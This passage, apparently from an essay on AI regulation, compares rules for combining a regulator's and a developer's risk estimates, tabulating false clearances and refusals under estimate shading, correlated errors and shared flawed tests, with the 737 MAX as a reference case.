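| Higher figure | 8% | 18% | 0.4% | 58% |
| Logarithmic average | 24% | 2% | 2% | 24% |
| Logarithmic average, threshold of 0.64 in 10,000 | 11% | 6% | 0.4% | 43% |
| Logarithmic average, 95% confidence | 0.9% | 32% | Under 0.1% | 83% |
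| Median with a third estimate | 16% | 3% | 3% | 16% |
| Fresh estimate on appeal against refusals only | 29% | 2.5% | 18% | 8% |

Shading triples false clearances under the plain average, from 8% to 24%, so the regulator would do better to ignore the developer's figure entirely. The higher-figure rule limits false clearances to 8%. An average with the stricter threshold gives 11% but far fewer false refusals than the higher-figure rule, so it still does slightly less harm overall under the weights used above for the two errors.

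That advantage disappears if the developer shades more. If it shades by a full order of magnitude, the regulator clears the dangerous model 29% of the time under the stricter average and 13% under the higher-figure rule. The higher-figure rule clears it at most 16% of the time, however low the developer's report, because the regulator's own figure must still be below the threshold. A regulator that uses an average therefore needs a good idea of how much developers shade, and the bank studies suggest that shading can get worse when accuracy matters most.

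The higher-figure rule is much more vulnerable to a regulator that overstates the risk. The regulator then refuses the safe model 58% of the time, more often than if it had never asked for the developer's figure. Averaging the estimates cuts false refusals to 24%, and taking the median cuts them to 16%. A society that worries mainly about overcautious officials should want either some weight given to the developer's figure or a third estimate.

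A blanket demand for 95% confidence protects best against shading because it leaves a wide margin between the average and the threshold. But that margin also means a slightly pessimistic regulator would block five out of six safe models. The regulator might not notice, because it would never see how those models performed.

The appeal rule has a 29% false-clearance rate whether or not the developer shades its risk estimate, because neither the regulator nor the panel uses that estimate. The rule looks better when the regulator overstates the risk, since the panel then clears many safe models that the regulator had blocked, but the rule still clears 18% of dangerous ones.

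### When both figures share a mistake

The most optimistic assumption in these calculations is that the errors are independent. The 737 MAX case shows how easily a regulator can adopt a company's assumption, and an AI regulator may have to rely on the developer's own tests. The next table covers two kinds of dependence. In the first, the errors average zero, but each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In the second, the errors vary independently, but a flawed test makes both the regulator's and the developer's figures half an order of magnitude too low. The third estimator and the panel don't rely on that test.

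| Rule | Correlation of 0.5: false clearance | Correlation of 0.5: false refusal | Both figures too low: false clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's figure alone | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| Higher figure | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| Logarithmic average | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Logarithmic average, threshold of 0.64 in 10,000 | 6% | 24% | 29% |
| Logarithmic average, 95% confidence (same cut-off as before) | 0.6% | 57% | 5% |
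| Median with a third estimate | 12% | 12% | 33% |
| Fresh estimate on appeal against refusals only | 25% | 6% | 58% |

The more correlated the estimates are, the less information the extra ones add, so every rule gives results closer to those from the regulator's figure alone. At a correlation of 0.8, a regulator using the higher figure would clear the dangerous model 10% of the time, and one using the average would clear it 15% of the time.

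The last column, where both figures are too low, is more worrying. The higher-figure rule's false-clearance rate there is ten times what it was with honest, independent estimates. An average with the stricter threshold does about as badly. The median does worse than either because two of its three figures share the flaw. If the third estimator also relied on the flawed test, the median would clear the dangerous model half the time. An appeal panel that relied on that test would raise the false-clearance rate to 75%.

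A regulator gains more from an estimate that rests on different evidence than from another opinion about the same evidence. In the 737 MAX case, a few dozen simulator sessions with ordinary pilots would have tested the FAA's assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would cope. A second analyst who made the same assumption would only have confirmed the FAA's estimate. For AI, the equivalent might be a team that attacks the model's filters without seeing the developer's tests or methods.

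### How far to trust the comparison

These error rates depend on the numbers in the example. If the two models' true risks were each a factor of ten from the threshold, the regulator's own estimate would be on the wrong side only 2% of the time, and the choice of rule would matter much less. But the regulator doesn't choose how close a model is to the threshold, and developers may design their models to land just below it.

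The assumed spread of half an order of magnitude is probably too small for AI. The fiftyfold gap in the running example would be typical of honest estimators only if the spread were about 1.5 orders of magnitude. With errors that large, the regulator's figure alone would lead to the wrong decision 37% of the time, and a plain average of the two figures would still do so 32% of the time. The higher-figure rule would clear the dangerous model 14% of the time and refuse the safe one 60% of the time. No formula can turn two estimates that poor into a reliable decision, so the regulator would gain more from improving the evidence.

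The assumption that errors are bell-shaped may also be wrong. If neither party has thought of a particular route to catastrophe, both estimates may be too low by several orders of magnitude. Such an error would be very rare under the distribution used here, but it may be one of the main dangers with a new technology. Conversely, an official who assumes the worst at every step of a calculation can overstate a risk by a similar amount.

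The comparison also treats the supply of AI models as fixed, although developers will respond to the rule. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that knows more than its regulator and decides how much to test a product before submitting it. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to wrongly approve products from large firms, which can test more cheaply, and its wrongful refusals fall mainly on small firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. A regulator's error rates could therefore differ between a large AI developer and a start-up even if it treated their figures the same way.

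The calculation also assumes that the regulator follows its rule. The FAA, however, projected more than fifteen crashes and still let the aircraft fly. If political or commercial pressure led an AI regulator to clear one in five of the models it should refuse under its rule, false clearances would rise from 2.5% to 22% under the higher-figure rule and from 8% to 26% under the average, assuming honest and independent figures. The average would then clear dangerous models only about 1.2 times as often as the higher-figure rule, instead of about three times as often.
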